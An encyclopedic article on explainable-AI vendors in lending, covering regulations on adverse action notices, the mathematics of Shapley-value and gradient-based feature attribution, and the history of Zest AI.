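# Explainable-AI companies before mechanistic interpretability startups: their methods, customers and market fortunes

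## The duty to explain credit decisions and the companies that grew from it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for working out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. From about 2017, several companies sold these methods as software, mainly to banks, other lenders and insurers, which use models to make decisions about people and have to account for the results to regulators and sometimes to the people themselves. Some companies explained single decisions. Others built models simple enough to need no separate explanation, and a later group monitored models in use and sent alerts when their behaviour changed. Since about 2023, startups such as Goodfire have sold explanations of large language models, drawn from the numbers these models compute internally. Researchers call this approach mechanistic interpretability.

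The explainable-AI business began largely in credit. US lenders have had to give rejected applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s, long before they used models whose decisions were hard to explain.

### Models that a person can read

A traditional credit scorecard is a sum. Each input variable (a quantity fed to the model, such as card utilisation, the share of a credit limit that a borrower has drawn) earns the applicant some points, and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. Logistic regression works in much the same way. If p is the probability that the borrower repays, the model is

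log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is an input variable and each b is a fixed weight. The term b₁x₁ is everything that the first variable contributes on this scale, whatever values the others take. Anyone with the weights and the application form can see what hurt the applicant.

A boosted-tree ensemble has no such term. The training program fits a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the input variables, then fits a second tree to the errors left by the first, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. One tree is easy to read, but card utilisation may appear in two hundred of them, alongside income in some and recent loan applications in others, so a rise in utilisation can lower one applicant's score sharply and leave another's unchanged. A neural network, which passes weighted sums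 of its inputs through layers of non-linear functions, mixes the variables even more. The lender has every number in the model, but no single number gives the effect of one variable.

A lender can explain a model's decisions in two ways. It can use an inherently interpretable model, whose form lets a person read how each input variable affects the output, and accept any loss of accuracy that results from this restriction. Or it can train whatever model it likes and add a post hoc explanation, which can be wrong because a separate procedure computes it afterwards. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

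### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's requirement that a lender not simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. In practice, lenders choose from lists of standard phrases, known as reason codes.

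The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, publishes official commentary on the reasons lenders give for denying credit. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was scored and was a principal reason for the denial, the notice must say so. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB also considers it unlikely that giving more than four reasons will help the applicant.

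The commentary even describes the arithmetic. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or it may use the average of all applicants. The choice matters. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120 and an applicant who scores 85:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
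|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 15 | 45 | 30 | 48 | 33 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 27 | −3 | 32 | 2 |

When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, card utilisation is the main reason for the denial by a wide margin. If the comparison is with all applicants, the main reason becomes length of credit history, which the applicant can do little about. The CFPB accepts both methods. The case or group used for comparison is called the baseline, and choosing one is similarly difficult in the methods that vendors sold for more complex models.

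The first column of the table is missing for boosted trees, because these models award no points to a factor by itself. The CFPB also accepts any other method with results "substantially similar" to the two it describes, which allowed vendors to sell software for the task. The software had to divide a complex model's score among its input variables, so that a lender could rank the shares as it used to rank points. Many vendors used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The commentary contains no test of similarity for a model that never had points, so a lender that relies on such software faces legal uncertainty that a scorecard user does not.

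A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers decisions based on a credit bureau's data. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must notify them and disclose the credit score it used, along with the score's key factors. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* defines these as the elements that lowered the person's score, listed in order of their effect. It limits the list to four, though the number of recent enquiries may be added as a fifth.

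The CFPB's commentary states that disclosing the key factors behind a bureau's score does not satisfy ECOA, which requires reasons for the lender's own decision. A lender that feeds a bureau score into its own model, along with income and bank records, must still explain that model.

### What the bureau added and then withdrew

CFPB (2022), a guidance document known as Circular 2022-03, states that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for the lender itself to identify them accurately. CFPB (2023), known as Circular 2023-03 and issued in September 2023, states that lenders using AI or complex credit models may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices if those reasons fail to identify the real ones accurately and specifically. Lenders might have thought it safe to tick the nearest box because the notes to the CFPB's sample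 forms state that proper use of the forms satisfies the rule.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau revoked many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025). According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that people should not rely on unlawful guidance, and that even lawful guidance should return only where it was needed to reduce compliance burdens.

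This left in place the duty that the circulars interpreted, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. Both remain in force in December 2026. The bureau's July 2026 overhaul of Regulation B dealt with discrimination and kept the commentary on accurate reasons. There is no longer an explicit federal statement that complexity is no excuse for inaccurate reasons, but lenders are still not allowed to send them.

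Colorado is going further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and offer a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Showing all the data is a different requirement from giving the principal reasons, and a lender can meet it with good records and no attribution method.

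### Model risk management

Bank examiners want explanations too. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management, meaning a bank's procedures for documenting, validating and monitoring the models it uses. The Federal Reserve issued its version as letter SR 11-7. The guidance centered on "effective challenge", which means critical review of each model by objective experts with enough independence and standing to force a change. Reviewers should assess the model's design, compare its predictions with what later happened, and monitor it in use. A validator who cannot understand a boosted-tree model has trouble assessing its design, so explanation software had a second possible buyer inside the bank, separate from the staff who write letters to applicants.

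On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the same broad parts of validation. It also acknowledges that for some models, "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This is about as close as bank guidance comes to describing the vendors' product. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the seller does not disclose the code and data.

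The guidance, though, puts little pressure on banks. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework.

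In November 2026 the OCC also issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when it rates a system's risk, and adds that the framework creates no new requirements. An examiner may well ask how a bank explains its credit model, but the bank's obligation to have an explanation still comes mainly from consumer law.

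### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bases the duty to explain on a person's right to know how their data is used. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. For years it was unclear how much a scoring company had to reveal.

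The Court of Justice of the EU clarified part of the duty to explain automated credit decisions on 27 February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, but did not have to hand over its algorithm. If the company claims business secrecy, the authority or court must see the information and weigh the interests on each side.

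The GDPR sets a different standard from the American one. A US notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation. Four such phrases are unlikely to let a European applicant understand how a scoring company reached its result, so software that produces only reason codes probably meets only part of the GDPR's requirements.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. When an organisation makes a significant decision with a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act treats assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, and since Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, it is unclear how an applicant could use it before then.

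### Three questions, and who came to answer them

Customers asked explanation vendors for three things, which vendors tended not to distinguish in their sales material. The first was an explanation of why the model had made a particular decision. Producing one requires the applicant's data, a baseline and a method for dividing up the score.

Another question was whether the model was fair, meaning how its outcomes differed between groups. Explaining a single case cannot settle this. An analyst needs many cases and must know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. A notice can truthfully give rental history as the reason for a refusal even when rental history is a proxy for race across the whole portfolio. The Federal Reserve warned of this risk with rent and employment records in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

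The federal rules behind the fairness question recently narrowed. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, under which the CFPB no longer reads ECOA as covering disparate impact, meaning lending policies that harm a protected group without a legitimate business justification, whatever the lender intended. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the rule opposed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a challenge by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development group on 29 October, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*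 counts it as the second. No court appears to have suspended the rule by early December.

Customers also wanted to know whether the model was still working. Software records the model's inputs and outputs and looks for drift, a change from the data the lender used to build the model. Lenders often have to rely on this indirect sign because a loan granted today may take a year or more to go bad. Retailers that forecast demand and advertisers that predict clicks also need to know whether their models still work, although they don't have to send adverse action notices.

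The industry began roughly with explanations for regulated decisions and later moved to general-purpose tools. By 2017, Zest AI was selling lenders machine-learning models that came with explanations. Equifax, in credit, and Akur8, in insurance pricing, instead restricted their models so that a person could read them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that paid university and company teams to develop and test new methods. Fiddler and TruEra, founded in 2018 and 2019, began by offering explanations for any customer's model and moved towards monitoring. Arthur, WhyLabs and Arize, which started between 2018 and 2020, made monitoring their main business. The mechanistic interpretability startups came last, out of research on neural networks, and had no equivalent of Regulation B to create demand for their products.

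## How feature attribution turns a score into reasons

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its input variables. Most explanation vendors used the Shapley value, a rule from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how players who cooperate in a game should share their winnings. In a credit model, the input variables are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score.

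### Two warning signs

A hypothetical lending model uses two warning signs, high card utilisation and a missed payment. It predicts a 5% risk of default for an applicant with neither sign, 15% with high utilisation only, 20% with a missed payment only and 50% with both. The lender wants to know how much each sign contributed to the 45-percentage-point difference between an applicant with both signs and one with neither.

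The separate effects do not add up to the gap. High utilisation alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 15, which leaves 20 points that appear only when the two occur together. Shapley's rule starts from the baseline and switches the variables to the applicant's values one at a time. It records how far the score moves at each step, then averages over every possible order. Two variables have two orders:

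| Order | Utilisation adds | Missed payment adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 10 (5% to 15%) | 35 (15% to 50%) | 45 |
| Missed payment first | 30 (20% to 50%) | 15 (5% to 20%) | 45 |
| Average | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Each variable's value is its separate effect plus half of the 20 shared points. The missed payment has the larger value, so it would come first on the notice.

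With n variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and |S| is the number of variables in S. v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i, and the second is how much the output changes when i is added to S. In the loan example, S is either empty or contains the one other variable, and each case has a weight of one half.

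Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, which the online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* sets out for lenders:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each variable's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

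The proof breaks any game into simple pieces, in each of which a group of players earns a fixed amount only if all of them take part. Symmetry and efficiency require an equal split within each group, as with the 20 shared points above, and additivity allows each player's shares to be added across the pieces. Utilisation gets exactly half of the joint effect because of these axioms, not because of any evidence about borrowers.

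Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of algorithms for computing or estimating Shapley values, which they released with a free software library. They argued that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions similar to Shapley's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that this claim fails without symmetry, a condition Lundberg and Lee had dropped as redundant. They found a rule that meets all three conditions but gives different answers. It adds the variables in one fixed order without averaging over different orders, so for a product of three equal inputs the last one gets all the credit.

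This repair leaves a wider problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only once someone has defined v, the model's output when some variables are absent. A credit model usually cannot run with arbitrary fields empty, so the software has to fill them with substitute values.

### Changing the baseline

In the loan example, the software filled the empty fields with the values of an applicant who had neither warning sign. Suppose the lender instead compares the same person with an applicant who has a missed payment. That applicant's risk is 20%, so there are 30 points to explain. Because both applicants have a missed payment, filling in that field changes nothing in either order, and the software assigns all 30 points to utilisation.

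The first stated reason is now utilisation, although the model, applicant and decision have not changed. Both answers are right. The earlier one explains why the applicant looks riskier than someone with a clean record, and the new one explains why they look riskier than someone who has also missed a payment.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit-bureau data to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a low score. In each of five runs, they compared 400 declined applicants with people who had narrowly passed. They explained each applicant's score first against 50 of these people chosen at random, then against the 50 whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained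 model with the simulation's true formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

One of these applicants had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly drawn group also had an average utilisation of 53%. Compared with that group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log-odds (the scale of the logistic formula), and card borrowing contributed −0.07. A contribution can exceed the gap because other variables count in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group also had a late payment, but their average utilisation was 27%. Compared with them, card borrowing contributed 1.14 and late payments only 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because its change was the largest of its kind. Both groups had passed narrowly, and Regulation B suggests a comparison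 with such applicants but doesn't specify which group a lender should use.

### The cost of trying every order

The formula needs the model's output for every set of variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets. Ten variables have 1,024 sets, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Vendors and lenders had several ways to avoid evaluating every set.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, uses a simple linear model instead of Shapley values. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the original model on each. It then fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the applicant's record, and reports the coefficients as the explanation. The user has to choose how wide a neighbourhood around the record to consider. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* notes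 that there is no standard choice, that a narrow neighbourhood fits noise, and that a wide one can describe applicants quite unlike this one. Lundberg and Lee showed that with its usual settings LIME need not reproduce the original model's output or respond consistently when a variable's effect grows. LIME also has no natural way to compare the applicant with an approved one, who may be far outside the neighbourhood.

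KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression and changes its weights. Each data point in the regression is now a set of variables, present or absent, and a set of size s out of n has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten variables, a set containing one variable weighs 70 times as much as a set containing five. The very small and very large sets show most clearly what a single variable does. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP works on any model, but an exact answer still needs all the sets, so in practice it samples them. The textbook suggests about 2,000 samples for 25 variables and at least 10,000 for 100, and the answers vary somewhat from run to run.

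TreeSHAP is faster because it uses the structure of the trees. The algorithm (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*) sends a record down each tree. At a split on a variable that is present, the record follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At a split on an absent variable, it follows both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. The algorithm tracks all the sets and their sizes at once, without listing them. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces the computation from the order of T·L·2ⁿ to T·L·D². A model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 input variables took 0.08 seconds to explain, which made attribution practical for lenders that score applicants in real time.

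An older method for trees was also quick, but it assigned credit only in the order of the tree's splits. Lundberg and colleagues showed the fault with a toy model of disease risk that predicts 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the old method gave cough 40 of the 60 points above average. They then added 10 to the prediction for anyone with a cough, which moved cough to the top of the tree and reduced its credit to 25. Cough's Shapley value rose from 30 to 35. The team also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the original 60 points, and the most popular answer was an equal split, which mildly supports the axioms as a description of what people find fair.

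Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi named and analysed, fills absent fields with the values of one reference case, so each set of present fields needs only one run of the model, with no averaging over a population. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted it for declined applicants at Wells Fargo, and the bank later applied for a patent. They consider exact calculation practical up to about 20 variables. Beyond that, they expect many variables to overlap and recommend grouping them, which also reduces the calculation. They rejected LIME because a straight-line approximation of the model around the declined applicant may fit badly at the approved applicant used for comparison.

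### Integrated gradients

Another shortcut works for neural networks, whose outputs usually change smoothly with their inputs. Software can compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. A simple attribution multiplies each input's gradient by the difference between the input and its baseline value. This gives the wrong total even for f = x₁·x₂. Take a baseline of (0, 0) and a case (a, b). The gradient for x₁ at (a, b) is b, so x₁ gets a·b. x₂ also gets a·b, so the total is 2a·b, twice the output.

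Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case. At a fraction α of the way along, the inputs are (αa, αb) and the gradient for x₁ is αb. Therefore

IG₁ = a × ∫₀¹ αb dα = ab/2

and x₂ gets ab/2 too. The shares now add up to the output. With a baseline of (a′, b′), the share of x₁ becomes (a − a′)(b + b′)/2, the same expression that Nair and colleagues derived for the Shapley split of a product. The loan example behaves in the same way. If u and m run from 0 to 1 for utilisation and the missed payment, its predictions fit the formula 5 + 10u + 15m + 20um, and integrated gradients again give 20 and 25 points.

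The two methods give different results on other functions. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is zero and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that equals 1, because only that input limits the result. The Shapley rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients are uniquely justified, but researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of axioms under which the method is unique. The main attraction of integrated gradients is that they need only roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations, even for an image with 10,000 pixels.

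Gradient methods do not work on decision trees, because a tree's output is flat until an input crosses a threshold, where it jumps. If the tree splits at a utilisation of 50%, moving from 30% to 31% changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero. At the threshold, the gradient does not exist. Plain gradients would therefore give every variable a score of zero for every declined applicant, and so would integrated gradients, which would only add up zeros along a line. Zest AI developed a variant, generalized integrated gradients, for models with such jumps.

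Nair and colleagues think the jumps in a tree model's score make any explanation of the model difficult. Two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and their scores then differ by the same amount however similar they are. Combining many trees makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them.

### From attributions to reason codes

Nair and colleagues also show how a bank could turn attributions into a notice. They simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten input variables and trained a neural network under constraints so that, for instance, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. The model declines anyone with a default risk above 25%.

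The bank first chooses a baseline. Nair and colleagues say lenders commonly use the best or nearly best value of every variable, and they suggest a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable, with a predicted risk of 1.6%. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline close to the approval line, because a notice should explain where the application fell short of qualifying.

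The bank's own example supports them. One declined applicant had a risk of 29.4%, which on the log-odds scale was 3.24 above the baseline but only 0.22 above the cutoff. About 93% of the difference that the method explains is therefore the gap between an excellent applicant, at the baseline, and a barely approved one, at the cutoff.

Next, the bank groups variables that measure nearly the same thing. A second applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, had four accounts recently past due. Shares of this applicant's gap from the baseline were as follows:

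| Group | Variables taken separately | Variables taken together |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (3 variables) | 31.3%, 28.9%, 16.6% | 75.7% |
| Length of credit history | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances (2 variables) | 0.5%, −3.4% | −5.5% |
| Utilisation (2 variables) | 0.0%, −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Recent enquiries (2 variables) | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without grouping, three of the top four reasons would be versions of "late payments". Grouping also avoids impossible records. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so a program that swaps in another person's utilisation but keeps the original balance and limit creates a record whose figures are inconsistent. A bank that already runs TreeSHAP on single variables cannot add up the results to get a group's value, because a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out.

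The bank then drops the groups with negative values, which helped the applicant, and sorts the rest by size. For the first applicant, length of credit history accounted for 59.4% of the gap, recent enquiries for 36.2%, balances for 3.9% and utilisation for 0.5%. Nair and colleagues name the first two as the reasons. The mathematics does not set a cutoff, so a bank that always sends four reasons would also mention utilisation, which barely affected this score.

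The last step is to match each group with a standard phrase. This is easy for length of credit history but harder for card borrowing, because that group's value does not show whether the notice should cite high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Sudjianto and Burakov leave that question open. A bank can use narrower groups, but it then risks impossible records and repeated reasons again.

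### What to put in place of an absent variable

SHAP's original definition, by Lundberg and Lee, sets v(S) to a conditional expectation rather than the output for a single reference case. This is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for the variables in S. If S contains only utilisation, and the applicant's is high, the average is over people with high utilisation, many of whom have also missed payments. This average is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee often approximated it by drawing values for the other variables from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's values for those in S. Researchers call this approximation interventional because it sets some variables without adjusting the others to match.

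When variables move together, the two versions can differ on which ones matter at all. In an invented example, a model uses missed payments and ignores utilisation. It predicts a 20% risk with a missed payment and 5% without one. Half of the population has missed a payment, and the same people have high utilisation. The average predicted risk is 12.5%, so an applicant with both is 7.5 percentage points above average. The interventional version attributes all 7.5 points to the missed payment. The conditional version gives each variable 3.75 points, because knowing either one reveals the other. The lender would then report utilisation as a reason even though the model doesn't use it.

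Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, concluded from causal reasoning that SHAP's approximation was right and its stated theory was wrong. They worried that others were "improving" the software by making it follow the theory more closely. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in the conditional version of SHAP, which follows that theory. When applied to a diabetes model that used only three of its ten variables, it gave credit to the other seven. It also behaves badly with sparse data. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data set, every variable gets an equal share of the credit, whatever the model does.

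The interventional version has its own weakness because it combines feature values that never occur together. For example, it may require the model to score a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The training data includes nobody like that, so the score may be arbitrary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's variables by both versions. They then replaced up to ten of the top variables with the population average, one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was almost inevitable because in a linear model the interventional value is the variable's weight times its distance from the average,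 which is the change the test measures. In a second experiment, they generated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spreads credit over correlated genes that a sparse model leaves out.

For an adverse action notice, the interventional version or a baseline case fits better, because Regulation B's commentary requires reasons that relate to factors the lender actually scored. The conditional version may help with the separate question of fairness. It can attribute part of a score to a protected trait that the lender left out of the model if other variables stand in for that trait. Such a result gives the lender reason to look for proxies, though Chen and colleagues add that ordinary correlation analysis can find them too.

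A vendor that says it uses SHAP could mean any of several versions. The original TreeSHAP fits neither description exactly, since it weights branches by how the training cases split. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg told them by email that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which uses knowledge of how the variables affect one another. If losing a job leads to missed payments, the interventional version counts only the job loss's direct effect on the score, while the causal version also counts its effect through the missed payments. A lender that uses the causal version has to defend its account of the causes as well as its model.

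### Why reasons do not tell an applicant what to change

A declined applicant may read the list of reasons as advice, but the method designed to give advice is the counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small change to the applicant's record that would have led to approval.

In the original loan example, the attributions are 20 points for utilisation and 25 for the missed payment. Lowering utilisation would cut the risk to 20%, and removing the missed payment would cut it to 15%. If the lender approves risks up to 25%, either change is enough. With a limit of 18%, only removing the missed payment is enough on its own, and with a limit of 10%, the applicant needs both changes. The attributions are the same in all three cases because the calculation doesn't use the approval limit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) makes a similar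 observation about Regulation B, whose two suggested methods compare applicants with group averages rather than with the decision boundary.

The ranking can even leave the most useful change out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation, which together add 4 to the log-odds of default but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either named factor. If a credit bureau had recorded utilisation wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

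Ranking each variable by the effect of changing it alone would work in this case but fail in others. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for a particular applicant. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify the Shapley ranking for its purpose, but they do not offer a replacement rule.

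Counterfactuals also depend on which comparison is chosen. Nair and colleagues considered using the nearest point on the approval boundary as their baseline, but warned that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different comparison for every applicant would be hard to explain to customers. The nearest point may also require something impossible, such as an older credit file. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that only the remaining variables receive attribution. This makes the attribution more useful as advice but can hide a principal reason for the refusal. A missed payment that the applicant cannot undo would get no points, as in the second version of the loan example, but under Regulation B a lender cannot leave it out if it was one of the main reasons.

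## Zest AI: explanations sold with the lending model

Zest AI builds credit models for lenders, along with software that gives the reasons for each refusal. Douglas Merrill, formerly Google's chief information officer, founded the company in 2009, and in October 2010 it began making small online loans itself under the name ZestCash.

### From lender to software company

Merrill presented ZestCash as an alternative to payday loans, and VentureBeat quoted him at the launch calling the payday business "fundamentally abusive". ZestCash's loans cost about half as much, but American Banker's *Startup Mines Consumer Data to Vet Loan Applicants* still put the annual rate at 180%, so a customer who borrowed $500 repaid about $900 over five months. Credit bureaus knew little about these customers, so ZestCash ranked them on hundreds of other pieces of information, including rent and prepaid phone payments.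 By 2015 the company had become ZestFinance and was offering loans at 26% to 36%, according to Fortune (2015).

In 2019, borrowers sued ZestFinance, Merrill and BlueChip Financial, a company founded by the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians in North Dakota, over loans sold as Spotloan. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2019) alleged that Spotloan was ZestCash under a new name, and that ZestFinance had brought in the tribe in 2012 to avoid state limits on interest. It also alleged that ZestFinance marketed, funded and underwrote the loans, that the tribe received about 1% of the profits, and that interest rates reached 490%.

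The defendants denied wrongdoing but settled. Under the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020), ZestFinance agreed to pay $18 million of an $18.5 million fund for about 366,000 borrowers, and BlueChip agreed to cancel the loans it still held. A federal court gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 February 2020 (Orrick, *District court approves $18.5 million “rent-a-tribe” payday loan settlement*, 2020).

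While the Spotloan business was still running, ZestFinance began selling its technology to other lenders. In February 2017 it launched ZAML (Zest Automated Machine Learning). According to its launch announcement, ZAML included tools for gathering and cleaning data, for training and combining models, and for explaining them. The company promoted the explanation tools as a way for lenders to comply with the rules on adverse action notices and discrimination, and to show colleagues what a model was worth.

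### Baidu and Ford

ZestFinance had tried the technology at Baidu, the Chinese search company, which made small loans for purchases such as clothing. Only about a fifth of China's population had a credit history, so the model used signals such as how people searched and moved between web pages. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-Fueled Credit Formula Might Help You Get a Loan* (2017) reports Merrill's claim that within two months Baidu was approving 150% more borrowers with no rise in losses. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, confirmed that the work had improved the company's predictions and praised ZestFinance's ability to explain "black-box" models. Neither man published data that outsiders could use to check the 150% figure.

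Some of these signals would be awkward to include in an American notice. Baidu found that people who visited gambling sites were more likely to default. A US lender that refused someone mainly because of this signal would have to tell the applicant. The company also said that its system assessed 100,000 data points for each borrower and that no single one was decisive, which it presented as a protection against bias. But a notice has room for only about four principal reasons, so a lender whose refusal rests on thousands of small signals has to group them under a few headings. The choice of headings partly determines which reasons look important. Chi Chi Wu, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, wanted lenders to explain whether such patterns predict repayment or merely happen to accompany it.

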